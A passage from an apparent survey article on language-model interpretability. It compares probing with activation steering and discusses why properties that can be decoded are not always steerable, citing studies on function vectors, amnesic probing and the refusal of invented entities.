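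Steering also changed the reasoning. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its wrong answer. Another correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged that same claim implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that inventing a suitable false premise takes intact reasoning, so steering must do more than cause general damage.

But many of the steered answers did show such damage. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 wrong answers produced by steering. It judged that 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, 47 had a false premise that supported the answer, and 40 had true premises but an unsupported conclusion. Incoherent reasoning became more common as steering got stronger. Many of these reversals therefore don't show that the answer is steerable.

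The steering also continued through the tokens that state the answer, so it may have acted directly on the choice of "yes" or "no" rather than on an earlier commitment, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason before answering, the vector still predicted answers about anachronisms with an AUC above 0.9, but adding it had a negligible effect compared with adding random vectors. Cox and colleagues speculate that such training makes the final answer depend more on the written reasoning.

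### How steering changes a belief

When one vector does steer a property, the effect on the model's probabilities should follow a simple rule. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive it by treating a model's behaviour as a degree of belief in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona. They assume that a linear probe gives the log-odds of the concept, and that the probe's weight vector lies along the concept's own direction. Adding m copies of the concept vector then raises the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt. Examples of the behaviour in the prompt also raise the log-odds, although each additional example adds less. If p is the probability of the behaviour and N the number of examples, then

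log [p / (1 − p)] = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where b is the model's initial leaning, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α describe the effect of examples.

Suppose a = 2 and b = −4, with no examples in the prompt:

| Steering strength m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Every step adds 2 to the log-odds, but the first step raises the probability by 10 percentage points and the second by 38. Steering can therefore seem to have little effect at first and then suddenly a large one. Steering and examples can also substitute for each other. If γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 16 examples to reach 50 percent without steering, but only 4 with one unit of steering.

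Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five sets of 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Each set represented a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. They used up to 128 examples and a difference-of-averages steering vector, and fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α. At steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Many S-shaped formulas would do well on that measure when behaviour ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. The correlation was 0.97 on a harder test, which was to predict how many examples it takes for the persona to become more likely than not.

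The rule holds only for moderate steering strengths. Steering usually worked in one or a few layers, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. The formula also describes averages over many questions better than individual questions. The experiments measured the model's outputs, so they did not directly test the derivation's assumption that the probe's weights match the concept vector.

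Success rates can mislead because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability by different amounts depending on its starting value. With a = 2 in the formula, one unit of steering raises a probability of about 12 percent to 50 percent, but raises one of about 0.03 percent to only about 0.25 percent. A researcher who counted changed answers would call the vector effective in the first case and useless in the second.

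### What predicts whether steering will work

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) avoid this problem by measuring the change in log-odds. They tested six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They built a difference-of-averages vector from half of each dataset, then used the other half to measure how steeply the score of the desired option rose relative to the undesired one as steering got stronger. This slope corresponds to *a* in the formula above.

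They compared the slope with four measures that need only the activations used to build the vector:

- **Signal-to-noise ratio:** the squared length of the steering vector, divided by the total variance within the two classes.
- **Alignment:** the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference within each individual pair of examples.
- **Manifold capacity:** how few randomly chosen dimensions are enough to keep the two classes linearly separable.
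- **Intrinsic dimension:** how many dimensions the individual differences effectively occupy.

| Measure | Correlation with steerability, by model | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

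Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, accounting for about 58 percent of the variance. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* similarly found, using 36 datasets and the chat version of Llama 2 7B, that steering was more reliable when the individual differences agreed in direction and when the two classes were well separated along the steering vector.

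A property can be easy to decode and still have a low signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose the means of two classes differ by 1 along one dimension, where each class has a standard deviation of 0.1, and both classes have a standard deviation of 1 along each of 99 other dimensions. A probe on the first dimension would separate the classes almost perfectly, since the gap is ten standard deviations. But the signal-to-noise ratio is only about 0.005, because the property accounts for so little of the total variation. The measure that best predicts steering therefore reflects how prominent the property is in the activations, rather than how well the best probe can read it.

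Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from known feature directions to see why the ratio predicts steering. The ratio had a 0.91 correlation with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction, but almost none with how much the features overlapped. They infer that steering works to the extent that averaging recovers the right direction. Because the artificial data involved no model, this result shows what the ratio measures, not what causes steering to succeed. They describe their evidence as correlational.

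They also didn't check whether steering made free-form text worse. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *RealControlBench* that steering methods remain unreliable in more realistic tasks, including those where a model uses tools over several turns. In all three models they evaluated, prompting for the desired behaviour did better than every steering method at following instructions and at succeeding in the follow-up step. With Qwen3-8B, one steering method scored slightly higher than prompting on the initial decision about whether to use a tool (42.0 percent compared with 40.5), but lower on the follow-up (16.25 percent compared with 24.5).

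### A cylinder around each input

Steering that works on average can still fail on particular inputs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that better vectors would not fully solve this. They keep the assumption that concepts are directions but drop the requirement that independent concepts be perpendicular, since a model may have more concepts than dimensions.

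For a given input, let v be the change in activation that would produce a fluent output expressing the target concept. Several concepts contribute to v, and the parts of their contributions perpendicular to v cancel out. In two dimensions, for example, v = (2, 0) could be the sum of (1, 1) from the target concept and (1, −1) from another.

A steering vector averaged over many inputs will usually point slightly away from v. It might be (2, 0.5) or (2, −0.5), both about 14 degrees from v. The first leans towards the target concept and the second towards the other one, so the hypothesis predicts that the first will activate the target more easily. In higher dimensions, a vector can lean away from v in any direction around it, which explains the image of a cylinder with the change v as its axis. Some sectors around the axis help the concept appear, while others suppress or delay it.

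Gao and colleagues argue that one can estimate how far a steering vector deviates from the axis, but not which sectors are helpful. In the example, v = (2, 0) could also come from (1, −1) for the target and (1, 1) for the other concept, and then (2, −0.5) would be the better steering vector. Knowing v alone does not distinguish the two cases.

The perpendicular parts of any sum cancel in this way, so the cancellation is not evidence for the hypothesis. The empirical claim is that the sector affects the outcome, and Gao and colleagues report consistent support for this across 100 concepts and several models. Their derivation also assumes an idealised space in which every point corresponds to a specific output, which may not be true of a middle layer.

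To support their view, they cite other research in which class separation did not consistently predict steering. Their view conflicts less with Bhattarai and Alhanai than it seems to, because the signal-to-noise ratio predicts the average effect over a dataset, while the cylinder is meant to explain why individual inputs differ from that average.

### Tracking answers instead of concepts

A more radical proposal, from *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), is that many vectors labelled "correctness" or "safety" mostly track the probabilities of the model's possible answers and don't represent those concepts at all. The paper defines an *answer basin* as the set of all texts the model could write that lead to the same answer, and the basin's *mass* as their total probability. Under this hypothesis, once the model has written an answer, a vector's activation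 reflects the mass of that answer's basin relative to the alternatives. Before that, the activation reflects how concentrated the probabilities are across answers, measured by the sum of their squares. For three answers with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, this sum is 0.54, compared with 0.33 if all three are equally likely.

Models usually give more probability to correct answers, so a probe for correctness and a probe for probability would normally agree. To separate them, Yu and colleagues trained some correctness probes on answer pairs where the model preferred the correct answer, and others on pairs where it preferred the wrong one. Both sets used the same label for "correct". They tested four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on three datasets covering science questions, social bias and safety. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, probes trained on pairs where the model preferred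 the correct answer chose correct answers more often than a baseline that ranks answers by the average log-probability of their tokens. Probes trained on the other pairs did worse than the baseline.

Some probes were trained only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable answer in each pair labelled as higher. On new science questions, these probes chose the correct answer 70 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 percent for the baseline.

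A steering vector built from correct answers minus wrong answers was added in Gemma 3 4B. Of the correct and wrong answers to a question, the vector gave the larger increase in probability to whichever one the model already preferred, even when that was the wrong one. If this holds more widely, a vector meant to make a model more truthful would mainly make it more confident, and would do the most harm on questions where the model is mistaken.

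The hypothesis also offers another explanation of what predicts steerability. When the model strongly favored one answer over the other, the differences between their activations were larger and more consistent in direction, and vectors built from them steered more strongly. Scaling the vectors to equal length removed much of this advantage. A high signal-to-noise ratio may therefore partly reflect how strongly the model already favors one training answer over the other. The hypothesis would also fit Marks and Tegmark's success in steering true-or-false judgements with a vector built from likely and unlikely text.

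The experiments show that a correctness vector can mostly capture probability, but they don't show that models have no direction for correctness. If the training pairs include only cases where the model prefers the wrong answer, low probability predicts correctness very well, so a probe will rely on it. A fairer test of whether a separate correctness signal exists would train on equal numbers of pairs where the model prefers the right answer and pairs where it prefers the wrong one. The steering result comes from one small model and two datasets.

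The hypothesis also doesn't extend easily to the other vectors described here. Sofroniew and colleagues built theirs from stories, which have no right or wrong answers. Cox and colleagues' vectors point towards "yes" rather than towards the more probable answer, and they could push a model away from the answer it originally gave. When the researchers compared those vectors with the unembedding vectors, the top words tended to be general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, rather than the answer labels.

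## Properties that can be read but not steered

Probing alone can't confirm that a network uses a property its activations encode, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also stresses, so researchers have to intervene on the activations too. A vector used to read a property can sometimes also be used to change it, but in many such experiments the output hardly changes or gets worse. There are several possible reasons for this.

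### Deleting a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model that predicts each word from the words on both sides. They reasoned that if BERT uses a property to predict words, deleting it should make the predictions worse.

To delete a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until the classifiers did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it got 94 percent of words right before any deletion.

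| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Words right after deletion | Words right after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (dependency label) | 76% | 11% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% | 13% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity type | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
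| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 94% | 94% |

Deleting part-of-speech information hurt the predictions much more than removing random directions did. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but deleting them slightly improved the predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, although six properties are too few to establish much.

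This deletion took place at the last layer, so BERT may still use phrase boundaries earlier in the network. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT and deleted phrase boundaries from one layer at a time, the damage was greatest in layers 5 to 7. Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier deletion removed. With the word visible, deleting part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 percentage points.

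The large drops in the table should be interpreted with caution too. Deleting grammatical roles removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which left little to predict words from. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a more precise way to erase a concept, also argued that it is hard to attribute the effect to the concept when a method removes hundreds of dimensions.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than the targeted deletion for two of the three. They then removed only one direction per label, computed from class averages. After they deleted grammatical roles this way, BERT got 79 percent of words right, compared with 94 percent after random removal. After deletion with LEACE,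 it got 87 percent. So BERT does use grammatical roles, but deleting them lowers its accuracy by 7 to 15 points, rather than the 87 points found with the original method.

### Counting shapes in an image

Activation patching shows more clearly where a network uses a property. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes an activation for each one, much as a language model does for each token. It also has an extra position, the CLS token, which collects information from the patches and supplies the final answer.

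In the last layers, a probe could read the total count with more than 90 percent accuracy from the activation of a patch containing a shape, but replacing that activation with one from an image with a different count had no effect on the answer. Patch activations at the final layer's output cannot affect the answer, because a standard vision transformer computes it from the CLS token alone.

The CLS token showed a similar mismatch. Probes could read the count from it with over 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang offer a preliminary explanation. They suggest that attention is still adding count information from the image patches in the middle layers, so the network replaces the patched value. The results come from one small network and 20 pairs of artificial images, but they show that a network can use a property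 without using every copy that a probe can find.

### Telling invented entities from real ones

Galeone and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2-2B about 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards (AUC 1.000). The model still made up an answer to most questions about invented entities.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* tested whether adding a detection direction to the model's activations would make it refuse questions about invented entities. The direction built from average activations made the model refuse less and fabricate more. But the direction built from unembedding vectors reduced fabrication from about 70 to 40 percent on a set of 100 invented entities, and the model still answered all 50 questions about real ones.

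Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from unembedding vectors. Its cosine was 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees) with the token-based detection direction and −0.06 with the activation-based one. In three other models, the token-based cosine was between 0.13 and 0.20. They consider these small but consistently positive token-based values a signature of the gap between detection and control.

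The word lists behind the two directions offer a simpler explanation:

- **Detection:** the average of "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This", minus the average of "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1".
- **Refusal:** the average of "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", minus the average of "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

"I" has a plus sign in both lists and "The" has a minus sign in both, while "It" has opposite signs. If all unembedding vectors were perpendicular and had length one, "I" and "The" would each add 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the inner product and "It" would subtract 0.05, for a total of 0.05. Dividing by the lengths of the two directions, √0.4 and √0.5, gives a cosine of 0.11. Real unembedding vectors aren't perpendicular, so this is a rough estimate, but the overlap could account for almost all of the 0.12. It could also explain why the value recurs in other models, since the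 researchers used the same lists for all of them. The value of −0.06 doesn't have this problem, but it is close to what two unrelated directions would give.

For JSON formatting, one vector both detects and steers the behaviour. Adding it removed the code fences from the answers to all 32 test questions, while none of 100 random vectors had any effect. Galeone and colleagues tested whether a cosine near 1 between the detecting and steering vectors identifies behaviours that researchers can steer, and rejected the idea. The cosine is 1 for JSON only because they used the same vector twice, and a JSON direction built from activations is almost perpendicular to the vector that works. Llama 3.2 1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refuses questions about invented entities every time without any steering.

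One proposed alternative is to check whether the vector that steers a behaviour also detects it. The JSON vector detects its behaviour almost perfectly, whereas the refusal direction separates invented from real entities with an AUC of only about 0.7. The comparison covers only two behaviours, so the proposal remains a hypothesis.

They also tried to bridge the gap by rotating the token-based detection direction towards refusal:

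d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_refuse⊥

where d_refuse⊥ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to d_detect. At 15 degrees, the result is still mostly the detection direction, with weights of 0.97 and 0.26. On 30 new questions with subtle inventions, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", adding this vector increased refusals from 13 to 60 percent. On 30 with obviously invented names, refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real entities.

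The rotation may have contributed little to these gains. The researchers did not test the unrotated direction on the new questions, but they did test it on the 20 invented entities they used to choose the angle. The model refused to answer about those entities 60 percent of the time without steering, 85 percent with the unrotated direction and 90 percent with the rotated one, a difference of one question between the two directions.

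The probe's perfect detection score may partly reflect unfamiliar spelling. Invented names contain unusual combinations of letters, and the length of a name's input vector, before any layer has run, already separated invented from real entities with 83 percent accuracy. However, an attention head that separated the two groups perfectly could also tell obscure real entities from common ones, which spelling alone is less likely to explain. The paper is a preprint from Alomana, a small Italian company, and most of its experiments use 20 to 55 questions per condition.

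An earlier study of the same model found that a signal for unknown entities does affect refusals. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find a feature that is active on names the model has no facts about. When they added its direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn, the model refused almost every question. The added vector was very large, about twice as long as the activation itself, so the reverse experiment is stronger evidence. When they changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along this direction, refusals became much rarer.

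Ferrando and colleagues found that the feature suppresses attention heads that fetch facts about the entity. This may explain why Galeone and colleagues, who steered in layers 20 to 25, had less success. When they switched off attention from layer 17 onwards, the model still answered 95 percent of questions about real entities correctly, so it must have fetched most of the facts before then. Amplifying a feature for unknown names in layer 22 up to fiftyfold did not change refusals. The model seems to use the information before the layers where they intervened.

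### Overthinking in medical questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied cases where a model usually gets a question right but sometimes reasons its way to a wrong answer. Liu had Llama 3.1 8B answer each medical exam question ten times. When at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled the long wrong answers "overthinking".

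A probe distinguished overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6 percent accuracy. The abstract reports this as balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, but the body of the paper puts balanced accuracy at 62.3 percent. Always guessing "not overthinking" would have been 66.7 percent accurate, and the probe found only 34 percent of the overthinking cases. Overthinking is therefore only weakly decodable, unlike the invented entities.

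Liu tried 29 combinations of vector, layer and strength, mostly on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Vectors aimed at the particular type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95 percent confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, the vectors changed 38 to 56 percent of answers, but more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

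The likely reason is that the overthinking direction overlaps with directions the model needs for the task. About 88 percent of it lies along a more general direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Steering along that general direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. According to a footnote, the removal used a simpler projection rather than LEACE, the method named in the abstract. Liu notes that the results fit two explanations equally well: the overthinking signal may share directions with useful computation, or the direction may itself be part of correct reasoning.

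A small trained network that adjusted each activation non-linearly did slightly better. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points. The p-value was 0.025, but this result came after many other attempts, so it is only preliminary evidence that a more flexible intervention could work.

Timing may also matter. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's accuracy was 54.4 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Liu concludes that the signal builds while the model reasons, so it is more useful for judging a finished answer than for preventing a mistake. Consistent with this, accuracy rose by 5.5 points when the model withheld the 40 percent of answers that a related correctness probe rated least reliable.

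### Paper losses and realized losses

People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper and fewer after a final loss, which economists call the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested language models for this effect by describing a gain or loss and asking for the size of the next bet. The models' answers depended on the description but did not follow the human pattern.

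Researchers working with Gemma 3 4B subtracted the average layer-18 activation for unrealized ("paper") outcomes from the average for realized ones. The realized version scored higher along the resulting direction in 91 percent of 756 new pairs of prompts, and in 81 percent of the pairs that asked about bets or investments. The researchers then added this direction at the last token, at several strengths. On a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, the average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "realized", and by 12 francs when they steered in the opposite direction. The median bet did not change at any strength.

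Walsh and Barkett argue that the vector wasn't simply too weak, because even a weak push in the opposite direction should have reversed the effect. But if a push is weak enough, random variation in the answers can hide the direction of its effect. In a separate check, they asked the model to label each scenario as "realized" or "paper". The push raised the share of "realized" labels only from 14 to 20 percent, so it barely changed even how the model classified the property itself. They treat this check as only diagnostic, because it used a slightly different vector and some prompts contained the instructions twice.

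The intervention also changed only one layer at one token, so the rest of the prompt still contained the original description, and later attention blocks could use it. If Gemma's bets don't depend on whether a loss is realized, even a perfect intervention on that property should leave them unchanged.

Comparing two related models avoids some of these problems. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar studied errors such as ignoring how common something is when judging its probability. In the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering along a probe's direction moved the rate of biased answers between 31 and 69 percent. In a model with the same architecture that was trained to reason at length, the rate varied by at most 5 points with no steady trend, although the bias was still decodable. The method works in the chat model, but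 Liu and Sreedhar allow that the reasoning model may need different steering strengths, steering at more layers, or an intervention that changes as the model reasons.

### Four explanations of a failure

Steering can fail on a decodable property for several reasons, each of which predicts a different experimental result. The network may not use the property at all, or it may use it at another layer or token. The probe may have detected something that tends to accompany the property rather than the property itself. Or the intervention may be badly designed, for instance because it is too weak or points in the wrong direction.

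| Explanation | Experiment and expected result | Which studies ran it |
|---|---|---|
| The network does not use the property | Delete it from every layer and token, with random deletions as a control. The output stays the same. | Elazar and colleagues and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, but not across all layers at once |
| The network uses it elsewhere | Patch or delete it at one layer and token after another. The output changes at some of them. | Huang and Chang, by patching; Elazar and colleagues, by deletion |
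| The probe picked up a correlate | Test the probe on inputs where the property and the correlate come apart. Its accuracy falls. | Galeone and colleagues, in part, with obscure and common real entities; Liu, for answer length |
| The intervention is badly built | Use the same method on a behaviour known to respond. It fails there too. | Liu, with refusal, where it worked; Walsh and Barkett, with a weak result |

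Patching is a good first test because it doesn't require a steering vector. It first copies the whole activation from an input that differs only in the property. If the output doesn't change, that is probably the wrong layer or token for an intervention. If it does, the next step is to copy only the component along the probe's direction. If this has no effect, the probe may track a correlate of the property, or its read direction may be too far from the encoding direction. If it works but adding a steering vector does not, the problem is the vector or its strength. Galeone and colleagues report copying whole activations only for JSON formatting, where it removed the code fences in all ten trials.

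A probe's high accuracy can hide the fact that it is reading a correlate. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes two sets of prompts, one about navigation and one about true-or-false logic, whose wording differed so much that a single random direction separated them with 82.5 percent accuracy on average. Comparing a probe with random directions, as well as with chance, shows how much of its accuracy comes from easy differences like these.

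A steering experiment can't settle whether a property can be steered if the intervention fails its own check. Before the main results were examined, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) required its steering method to be able to change a model's answer at the position where the model states it. The method changed none of 400 answers, so the paper reports the steering experiment as uninterpretable. The measurement can also be inadequate. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), small pushes along a perfectly decodable truth direction had no consistent effect, but the model was giving no true answers to begin with, so the test could have detected only an increase.

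Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain more precisely why a direction can fail. They measure a concept by the total probability q of the tokens that express it. For a small steering vector v, the change in q is approximately

Δq ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

Here J is the matrix of derivatives that turns a change in the activation into changes in the token scores, and r is a list with 1 for each token that expresses the concept and 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation run over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The three factors have separate meanings:

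- **Capacity**, σ(Jv), is how strongly the vector affects the output at all.
- **Responsiveness**, σ(r), is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. It equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50 percent but only 0.03 when q is 0.1 percent.
- **Alignment**, corr(r, Jv), is how well the vector favours the concept's tokens over others.

Low responsiveness may have limited steering on questions about invented entities. For the question about Norlandia, Gemma's last layer gave about 99 percent of the probability to "Nor", the start of the invented name. That left at most 1 percent for words that begin a refusal, so a small push in any direction could hardly raise their probability.

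Across 50 concepts and four models, Shafran and Geva found that low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. Low alignment could make a vector suppress its own concept. The output was sensitive to only a small set of directions, typically about 1 percent of the available dimensions, which changed with the context. When they trained probes using only high-capacity directions, steering improved by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by 3 percent. For these concepts, which they measured by the probabilities of particular words, part of the gap between reading and steering came from how researchers train probes.

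## Steering that works without a readable property

With invented entities, overthinking and paper losses, researchers could read something from the activations but had trouble using it to change behaviour. The reverse was true of the third coordinate in the worked linear example, which could steer the output although no probe could read it. That coordinate is an exception to the premise that a vector which changes behaviour as intended must correspond to something the network represents, and so must be readable. It is harder to show that a trained network contains anything like this coordinate, because information that one readout misses may still be there in another form.

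### Function vectors

If a prompt lists "hot: cold" and "big: small" and ends with "wet:", a language model will usually continue with "dry". Hendel and colleagues in 2023 and Todd and colleagues in 2024 found that such examples produce a task-specific direction in the model's activations. Adding this direction to the activations for a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. Todd and colleagues located their direction by intervening on attention heads and called it a *function vector*.

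Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used a simpler recipe. For each task, Nadaf took 15 prompts with five worked examples and the same 15 questions without examples, and subtracted the average activations at the last token:

f = average(h with examples) − average(h without examples)

The study covered 12 tasks, such as naming antonyms, capitals, past tenses and first letters, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each task had eight wordings. Nadaf tested each vector on its own wording and on the seven others. The tests on other wordings covered 56 ordered pairs per task in each model, or 4,032 in all.

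The function vectors worked well. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B named the right capital 8 percent of the time without examples, 84 percent with five examples, and 67 percent with the function vector, averaged over wordings. The vectors also transferred to other wordings. In the same model, antonym vectors succeeded 74 percent of the time both on their own wording and on others. The angle between the vectors for two wordings barely predicted whether one would work on the other. After accounting for the task, the cosine of that angle explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variance in transfer.

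### What the logit lens can miss

To read the activations, Nadaf used the logit lens, which treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. It applies the model's last normalisation step and takes the inner product with every unembedding vector:

score of token t at layer ℓ = normalise(h_ℓ) · u_t

At the last layer, these scores are the model's own prediction. The lens has no trained parameters, so it can't learn the task by itself, which is a common worry about probes. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if its first token was among the ten highest scores at some layer in more than 10 percent of cases.

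Nadaf expected to find tasks where the answer was readable but steering failed, but mostly found tasks where steering worked and the answer wasn't readable. In base Llama, the best vector for the capital task succeeded 88 percent of the time, while the lens ranked the capital in its top ten at most 5.6 percent of the time at any layer. For the first-letter task in the chat version of Llama, the figures were 96 and 4.7 percent.

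The overall count depends on a detail. The paper defines successful steering as an average accuracy above 10 percent over the eight wordings, but its published totals match the accuracy for the best wording. Applying the stated definition to the paper's own figures gives a different result for the 72 combinations of task and model:

| Outcome | Published count | Count using the average over wordings |
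|---|---|---|
| Steerable and readable | 58 | 53 |
| Steerable but not readable | 10 | 9 |
| Readable but not steerable | 3 | 8 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 |

Three of the eight readable but unsteerable cases are weak evidence because they involve reversing a sentence's sentiment, where the lens only had to distinguish two outcomes. Even so, the published asymmetry of ten to three mostly disappears. The large gaps on particular tasks still need an explanation.

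One explanation is that Nadaf used different runs of the model for the lens and the steering test. The lens runs had no examples in the prompt and no added vector. Base Llama seldom names the capital on such prompts, so there is little reason to expect its activations to contain the capital in a form close to output.

Nadaf also applied the lens after steering. For capitals in base Llama, the expected token still reached the top ten in at most 7.8 percent of cases at any later layer. Nadaf takes this to mean that the vector works without leaving a trace in the directions the unembedding vectors cover, perhaps by redirecting attention. But the lens at the last layer gives the model's actual prediction, so unless Nadaf left that layer out, the steered model can rarely have been about to write the expected token. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five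 tokens, while the lens test covered only the next one, so the model may have written another word before the capital. Alternatively, the lens test may have used the wrong version of the token, since models often have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it.

In Mistral's chat version, steering raised the lens's success rate on object colours from 1.2 to 91.8 percent. Nadaf proposes that function vectors write answers into Mistral's activations but redirect processing in Llama and Gemma. The contrast could also arise if steered Mistral gives its answer immediately more often.

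The logit lens can miss decodable information even when the measurement is correct. Suppose an activation is (0, 1) when the answer is "Paris" and (0, −1) when it is "Rome", and the unembedding vectors for those tokens are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The lens gives both tokens a score of zero in either case. A probe that reads the second coordinate separates the cases perfectly, and a later layer that rotates the activation a quarter turn clockwise would produce the right output.

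Nadaf tried two other readouts. One was a version of the *tuned lens*, which adjusts each layer's activations before comparing them with the unembedding vectors. It closed only one of the 14 gaps Nadaf counted for this check. However, this version could only rescale and shift each coordinate, so it would also fail on the rotated example.

The other readout was a small nonlinear network, trained to predict the answer from the activation and tested on words outside its training set. Nadaf compared it with a control network trained on shuffled answers. The readout clearly beat the control in five of the ten published cases, so in those cases the activation contained the answer in a form the logit lens couldn't decode.

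The remaining five cases are weak evidence that the property is absent. Three concern object colours, which had only about eight possible answers. Ten guesses can cover nearly all of them, so the control network scored between 88 and 99 percent, leaving little room to do better. The nonlinear network also missed answers that the logit lens found, scoring 5.6 percent on past tenses in base Llama against 67.8 percent for the logit lens. It probably scored so low because each verb has its own past tense, so most of the test answers had never occurred in training.

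A more basic difficulty is that the lens is used to look for an answer, whereas function vectors act as instructions, as Nadaf also concludes. When Nadaf compared the vectors themselves with the unembedding vectors, the top tokens were fragments such as "deo" and "aber", even for vectors that steered with over 90 percent success. The vectors also worked best a median of 12 layers before the answer became readable.

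One could test whether the controlled property is readable by training a probe to identify which task the examples demonstrate. Nadaf didn't do this, but the activations do contain a difference that such a probe could use. By construction, the average activations with and without examples differ by f, so their projections onto f differ by ‖f‖, the full length of the vector. Some of that difference may reflect only the presence of examples, whatever the task. Function vectors therefore show that intervening on an earlier variable can change an answer, but they don't yet show control without any readable property.

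### Many vectors with the same effect

Even if a steering vector has a readable meaning, other vectors might have the same effect. In 2024, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner reported on the forum LessWrong finding more than 800 orthogonal steering vectors that all made a model write code. If each vector represented "write code", the model would have more than 800 unrelated representations of the same thing.

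Linear algebra makes the finding less mysterious, though still odd. Suppose the tendency to write code responds linearly to changes along one direction. The squared cosines between that direction and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so with 800 equally effective vectors, each cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. Each vector would then need to be at least 28 times as long as a vector along that direction to have the same effect. So either most of each vector's length contributes nothing to the behaviour, or the response isn't linear.

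Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn the idea into a general claim. If J is the matrix of derivatives that Shafran and Geva used, from activations to token scores, and v₀ is a vector with Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

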